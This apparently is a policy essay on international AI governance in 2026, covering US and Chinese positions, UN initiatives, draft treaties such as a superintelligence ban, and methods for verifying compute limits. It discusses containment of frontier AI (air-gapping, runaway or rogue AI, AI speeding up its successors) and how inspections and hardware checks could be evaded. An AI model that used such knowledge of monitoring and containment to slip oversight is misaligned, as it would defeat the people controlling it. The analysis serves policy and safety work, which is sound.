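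The US government objects to letting foreigners share in decisions about controlling AI, but it doesn't object to all such control. According to Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, in mid-2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later let about a hundred American institutions have it. So the administration was willing to restrain a leading developer, and could do it quickly, when it made the decision itself.

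At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said he wanted AI to develop as a symphony of international cooperation, not as one country's solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He asked for greater awareness of the risks and for AI to stay under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above others'.

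That last complaint is presumably about American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. The controls also help explain why a slowdown would appeal less to Beijing than to an American company. A freeze at current capabilities would preserve an American lead that Beijing thinks Washington has protected unfairly. *China Daily*'s complaint about the developers' proposed club suggests that China also does not want to join an arrangement that others designed.

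The United States won't accept an authority above itself, and China won't accept rules it didn't help to write. To satisfy both, an institution would probably have to give each of them a veto, which would weaken it.

Neither government appears to have publicly offered to accept a limit if the other did the same. A government would lose very little by making such an offer if its rival refused, so one that prefers mutual restraint has some reason to make it. Perhaps neither wants mutual restraint. Each may also think it couldn't tell whether the other was complying, or fear that an offer would look weak at home.

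### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has founded its own international body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that the members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries.

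The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Neither Xinhua nor EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions any power to inspect developers, limit their work or punish them. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. Eisenhower made a somewhat similar offer of nuclear technology in 1953, but countries that got help through the nuclear agency had to accept inspections of it. China seems to have asked for nothing comparable.

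Support for the Shanghai organisation and the Norwegian-Finnish appeal overlaps. Kazakhstan's president signed the appeal, and its deputy prime minister signed the Shanghai agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony in Shanghai and later welcomed the appeal. But the United States is in neither group and China is in only one, so neither group could restrain both leading powers.

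### The UN's panel, its secretary-general and 400 scientists

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to a UN timeline, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The panel published a brief on safety and the loss of human control on the same day as the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

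The panel can't compel companies to share information, so Guterres publicly encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to help it. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that earlier in September he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats and said that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

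On 23 November, at a conference in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He wanted the framework to rest on principles, which suggests general duties more than a numerical limit on training. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the members. The General Assembly can recommend a framework but can't make states obey it.

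On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They want an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They say frontier models should at first be air-gapped, meaning that they run on computers with no connection to outside networks. They also want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body.

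A network connection is much easier for an inspector to check for than a dangerous capability. The rule might also have prevented the July attack. But a model that can't reach the internet is harder to train and test on many useful tasks, so a developer that ignored the rule would move faster than one that followed it. The scientists are therefore right that voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord, would not be enough.

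Not everyone in Europe sees a need for a new body. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI. Her own president had signed the appeal for a new institution less than three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible only if the institution is meant mainly for countries outside the EU.

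Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU. It gives the Commission much less power over a model that a developer is still testing in California, like the one behind most of the July attack.

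### Which steps change incentives?

| Initiative | United States | China | Cost to a member that raced anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish appeal | No | No | Some embarrassment |
| Paris Call | No | No | Some embarrassment; damages, if governments pass liability laws |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Yes | Perhaps worse relations |
| Understanding on military decisions | Yes | Yes | None, because it does not cover development |
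| Shanghai organisation | No | Yes | None known |

American export controls hurt China much more than anything in the table. Nvidia reported that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre chips. The controls may slow China's progress, but they give it no reason to hold back, because they apply whether or not its developers do. To reward restraint, Washington would have to offer more chips in return. It has already allowed some sales under licence, so it could adjust the controls. Critics would object that every chip it offered would also help China to catch up.

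The remaining steps mostly supply information, but information can still affect whether a government races if it changes that government's view of the danger. The leader in Aarne and Petrie's example would join an agreement if it believed the risk of catastrophe was 20% rather than 10%. A scientific panel could change such a government's mind without threatening it. This is a good reason to want Americans to take the UN panel seriously, and the US government's vote against it is a bad sign.

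Information can also make racing more attractive. If the two countries shared testing methods that cut the actual risk from 20% to 10%, the leader in this example would abandon the agreement and race. That is no reason to keep good tests secret now, because there is no agreement to abandon and both countries' developers are racing anyway.

Assurances between leaders are weaker evidence than test results. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise may not help build trust in an assurance game. In the version described at the start, even a state that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it will make the same promise as a state that intends to keep its word. A government would learn more from an action that a state planning to race would be unwilling to take, such as letting foreign engineers into a data centre.

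### Do modest forums grow into binding bodies?

Supporters of these initiatives often hope that a weak forum will lead to a strong one. The ozone treaty is a good precedent. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, two and a half years before the Montreal Protocol. The Convention required no cuts in CFCs, but it committed governments to cooperate on research and gave them a procedure for adding binding protocols. The Montreal Protocol then let a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the limits for everyone on chemicals it already covered, provided that majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of them.

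Talks on autonomous weapons began at the UN in Geneva in 2014 and had not produced a treaty ten years later. They were held under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a government that opposed a treaty could block any decision while taking part in every session and telling voters that it was working on the problem.

The difference may have come more from what governments wanted than from how the forums worked. The United States already favoured limits on CFCs in 1985, and scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole two months after the Vienna Convention. Even so, the rule allowing majority decisions made the ozone treaty easier to strengthen later. None of the AI initiatives appears to include such a rule.

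Accascina thinks that arrangements between laboratories and their own governments are quickly becoming permanent, because extending them is easier than building a multilateral one. He writes that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. He proposes starting with a small UN evaluation unit, built from assets the UN already has. Laboratories that let the British and American governments test their models would be invited to let the unit test them too, which would give the laboratories a credential they could show to the other 191 countries.

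The unit would be cheap and might be useful, but it could suffer from the same inertia that worries Accascina. If it began with no right to enter laboratories, governments might find it easier to leave it that way. A company that wanted a credential could also stop inviting an evaluator that refused to give it one. The IAEA, which Accascina uses as his model, grew stronger but never gained authority over the leading powers' arsenals.

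The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced the Seoul commitments in 2024 and, in Paris in 2025, a declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Political ambition fell over that period, but the national AI safety institutes that grew out of the early summits kept working together. The Paris Call signatories plan to build their evaluation framework partly on that network of institutes.

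Some governments have also become more ambitious. In February 2025 the five Nordic countries welcomed talks on creating the UN panel (Sweden Abroad, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). Nineteen months later, all except Sweden signed the appeal for an institution that could enable verification. The July attack may have influenced their decision more than any meeting did.

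A forum is most likely to replace a binding body when a government that could accept limits uses the forum as an excuse not to. This seems a small danger for AI so far, since neither Washington nor Beijing was about to accept a treaty anyway. The US–China dialogue is the most promising forum despite its modest agenda, because no agreement can work without those two countries. A sensible next step would be a written list of the incidents that each must report, with deadlines. This would be the first AI commitment between them that either could clearly be caught breaking, and it would not restrict anyone's research.

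## Draft AI agreements and whether cheating could be detected

Researchers have gone further than governments by drafting possible terms for a binding agreement. Their drafts differ on what should trigger a restriction, who may object to it, and what happens to a country that stays out. All of them depend on detecting violations in time. The tools for this range from existing customs records to AI chips that report on their own use, which mostly don't exist.

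### A ban controlled by two governments

The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. They think superintelligence could plausibly lead to human extinction, and they want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. They accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

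Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead.

| Training run, in floating-point operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports it beforehand, with all code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
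| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The draft's ban on training starts at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which several domestic rules apply. It would have forbidden the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24. People could keep using models that already exist. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

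The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. The council's members would also pay the whole regular budget, which is a reasonable way to cover the cost of founding the body.

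The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run an independent verification effort, but an intelligence agency can't insist on entering a building. The consensus rule for challenge inspections is probably the clause that most needs rewriting.

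The draft sets no threshold for entering into force. It relies on the two leading powers to attract other countries, mainly by refusing to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. When one member suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, though the consensus rule seems to let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

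A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It's hard to imagine either superpower complying. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut off the other's clusters.

### A pause when auditors find too much risk

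*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead. Training a model with more than a certain amount of computation would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

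Under the proposal, the institutes would set the threshold. Earlier proposals it reviews suggest figures from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models.

A developer that could show its model was safe would be free to continue, which makes this treaty easier to accept than a ban. But the tests may not be good enough to show this. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether institutes should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti recommends tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would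 make developers prove that their models are safe, though they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A treaty that put the burden on the institutes might let dangerous models through, while one that put it entirely on developers could amount to a ban. Scholefield and colleagues choose something close to the second rule, since the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable.

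The institutes also have a conflict of interest. Each may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. A government that wanted to race could have its institute approve everything. The proposal doesn't let other members overrule that institute by vote, and it includes no penalty for a state that ignores a required pause and no withdrawal clause.

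### Certificates for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. A country would earn certification by adopting and enforcing international standards. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the plan, a company would need a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could turn away unlicensed companies. Trager and his co-authors suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations.

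*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan from the Centre for the Governance of AI, names the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping as models, along with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that these bodies monitor whether governments adopt the recommended rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them.

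Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. In the stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Each new member automatically adds to the pressure on those still outside, which is the tipping effect that Barrett described for trade sanctions. The plan also has less need for a separate penalty for leaving, because a country that left would lose its certificate and the trade that went with it.

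The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can recognise a crate of chips but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Using the ban against a major power would also hurt other members. If the United States lost its certificate, they would have to give up American software that their economies rely on. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

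| | Superintelligence ban | Conditional treaty | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | United States and China first; outsiders can't buy AI chips | Must include the United States and China; trade and shared benefits attract others | Any country that meets the standards; outsiders lose trade |
| Finding cheats | Technical body, plus US and Chinese intelligence | AI safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | Reviews of each country's rules and enforcement |
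| Sanction | Loss of hardware, economic sanctions, military action | A pause for the developer, but no stated penalty for its government | Loss of the certificate and of trade |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | No clause | Presumably the same as losing the certificate |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip as it was made and track it to a data centre. But China's growing chip industry would need inspectors too.

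Sales and customs records already exist. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible kind of verification, followed by satellite and other remote sensing, inspections, and then checks built into hardware. Records are weakest on chips that have already disappeared, and tracking new chips wouldn't find those. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

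A large data centre is detectable from its size, heat and electricity supply. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. The table combines the draft's judgements about how hard clusters are to find with its estimates of how long they would take to reach the 10^24 limit.

| H100s in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
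|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence agencies can probably find it | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Harder still | 2 years |

Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 chips could almost complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit above which runs are forbidden. But that limit is cautious, and companies have trained dozens of models above it without catastrophe. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about four months to train it, and a cluster of 10,000 would need more than three years. That would give intelligence agencies a fair chance of finding a secret project in time. Their chances therefore depend on how much computation a dangerous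 model needs, which is unknown.

The search would also take time. The draft's main text gives members 120 days to declare and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but according to its appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take two years.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so inspectors could require slow network cables to hinder training. This check is simple, but new training methods could defeat it.

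For a declared training run, inspectors could read the code and data and save copies of the model at intervals. They could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether they got the same results. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 50 random stretches would expose it 92% of the time. This would take days or weeks, and inspectors would learn nothing from it about chips the developer hadn't declared. Some governments already require companies to report large runs, but no international body repeats them.

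Chips could eventually do much of this work themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe a small security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip, that would certify what the chip had done. Results could arrive almost immediately. Commercial chips already contain security processors, but Aarne and Petrie think most are unlikely to be secure enough for a treaty, because manufacturers designed them for lower stakes and rushed them to market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a treaty inspectorate and a domestic regulator need substantially different things from hardware. A regulator mainly has to worry about companies, which it can fine for tampering, while chips used to verify a treaty might have to withstand a government's best engineers for years.

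In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that chips able to resist covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by November 2025, so they restarted the estimate from then. Governments would then need perhaps another year or two to retrofit existing chips, or longer to replace them.

Until then, people on site would have to do most of the work. Nuclear oversight offers precedents. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Similar arrangements for AI would need trained staff and permission to enter, but not a new kind of chip.

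| Method | What it reveals | Speed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who has bought chips, except smuggled ones | Weeks to months | Records exist; a complete international register is only a proposal |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres, but not their work | Days to weeks for known sites | Exists |
| Repeating declared runs | Whether a developer described its run honestly | Days to weeks | Reporting exists; international checks are only a proposal |
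| Chips that certify their use | What each chip did | Almost immediate | Components exist; a version fit for a treaty does not |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips and signs of hidden work | About a day after approval | Exists in other fields; only a proposal for AI treaties |

### What an inspection gives away

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. This is Coe and Vaynman's main explanation for why arms control is rare, and they find evidence for it in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. What UN inspectors learned while looking for forbidden weapons in Iraq could also help an enemy choose what to bomb. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

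Exposure also makes restraint less rewarding, which the repeated prisoner's dilemma can illustrate. There, an agreement could survive six rounds of undetected cheating at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose inspections also cost each member 1 point a round in exposed secrets for as long as the agreement lasts. Restraint is then worth 2 instead of 3, undetected cheating is worth 4 instead of 5, and open racing is still worth 1. The condition for restraint becomes

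δ^L ≥ (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67,

and the longest tolerable delay falls to three rounds. Inspections that cut the delay from seven rounds to four would have saved the agreement if they had exposed nothing. At this price they don't.

Model weights are especially dangerous to expose because, unlike missiles, they can be copied, and an inspector with a copy has the whole model. The superintelligence draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. However, developers must give the technical body copies of their models on request, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Under another clause, members won't gain access to models they didn't train. Scher and colleagues presumably meant that clause to override the others, but a treaty would have to make that explicit.

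Military computing raises a different problem. The draft requires a register of every large cluster's location and size, updated at least every 90 days, which an enemy could use as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a member cheats, but a defence ministry would see that as a reason not to join.

Inspectors who don't work for a rival might keep secrets better, but spies could recruit them or break into their computers. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could reduce suspicion, and the superintelligence draft requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspection team. But that draft also gives the two superpowers access to everything, so neutral inspectors couldn't withhold information from either of them.

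Inspections could also be less intrusive. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors waited at the gates of former missile factories. Without entering, they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a forbidden missile. An inspector outside a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. These measurements would show roughly how hard the chips were working but might not distinguish training from other uses. For sensitive military sites, the draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This seems necessary for armed forces to agree, but it would give a cheating government an obvious place to hide a project.

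The most promising way to reduce the conflict between transparency and security is a check that reveals only whether a developer has complied. For example, a chip could certify that it had not been used in any training run above the limit, without disclosing the model, the data or the user. This would remove much of the conflict, provided that both sides trusted the chip.

That trust would be hard to earn. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Rivals could design the security processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could build its own processor, and the chip would shut down whenever the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think using two processors might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which governments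 could easily afford.

Inspectors would still have to check that factories built the approved design. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training than theft, because forbidden training on a large scale would need many compromised chips, while stealing a powerful model might need only one.

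### Cheaper training and secret projects

A limit on computation gets weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what a run of 10^24 achieves now. Sixteen H100s, which inspectors would not be monitoring, could complete that smaller run in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

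Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well as limit computing. Developers could use only approved techniques in monitored runs, and officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. That's few enough to watch, but they concede that a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice. The research ban is technically the weakest part of the draft and probably one of the hardest to defend politically, but without it the computing limits might last only a few years.

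The conditional treaty would instead let the institutes revise the threshold and add other measures of risk. A certifying organisation could do the same. Some researchers favour revising the threshold every couple of months. But each time it was lowered, the rules would cover more developers, until there were too many to audit.

The ban also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable of helping much to build superintelligence. If AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors, as Amodei feared in September 2026, inspectors would also have to check how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive and might become impossible.

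Secret state projects are a more familiar problem. To detect them, the superintelligence draft relies on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by members. Whistleblowing could work better than it has for other weapons, because a secret project would need many staff, some of whom might fear superintelligence themselves. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply their treaty to military models too, with much the same methods. The certification plan covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier to negotiate but leaves out the projects a rival would fear most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national laws also frequently exempt defence and national security, and that the separate rules for those fields are often unpublished.

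### Weak enforcement at home and abroad

A government may also join in good faith but fail to control companies on its territory. The superintelligence draft would make owners report their clusters and possibly pay them to move chips into monitored buildings, with foreign inspectors present. Scholefield and colleagues would have cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they used. The certification plan addresses this problem most directly, because a country could lose its certificate for failing to enforce its own laws. But losing the certificate would punish the whole country for the conduct of perhaps one company, so the organisation might be tempted to overlook violations that don't cause a scandal.

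The last difficulty is that governments may not impose the sanctions they promised. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states. The stronger version of the certification plan puts trade restrictions into national law in advance, so a government that changed its mind would have to repeal them in public. This improves on a promise to consider sanctions later, although a legislature under pressure from importers could still repeal the restrictions.

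The agreement Scher and colleagues propose ultimately relies on force, and they point out that Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. North Korea faced sanctions after it tested a bomb, and they didn't stop its weapons programme. A threat to bomb data centres might therefore restrain a small state, but it is much less believable against China or the United States.

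Between those two, the most believable penalty for cheating is that the other would start racing again. The superintelligence draft keeps this option open by letting members keep their chips, but this also means a cheat could move quickly. Destroying the chips would slow both the cheat and the retaliation by years.
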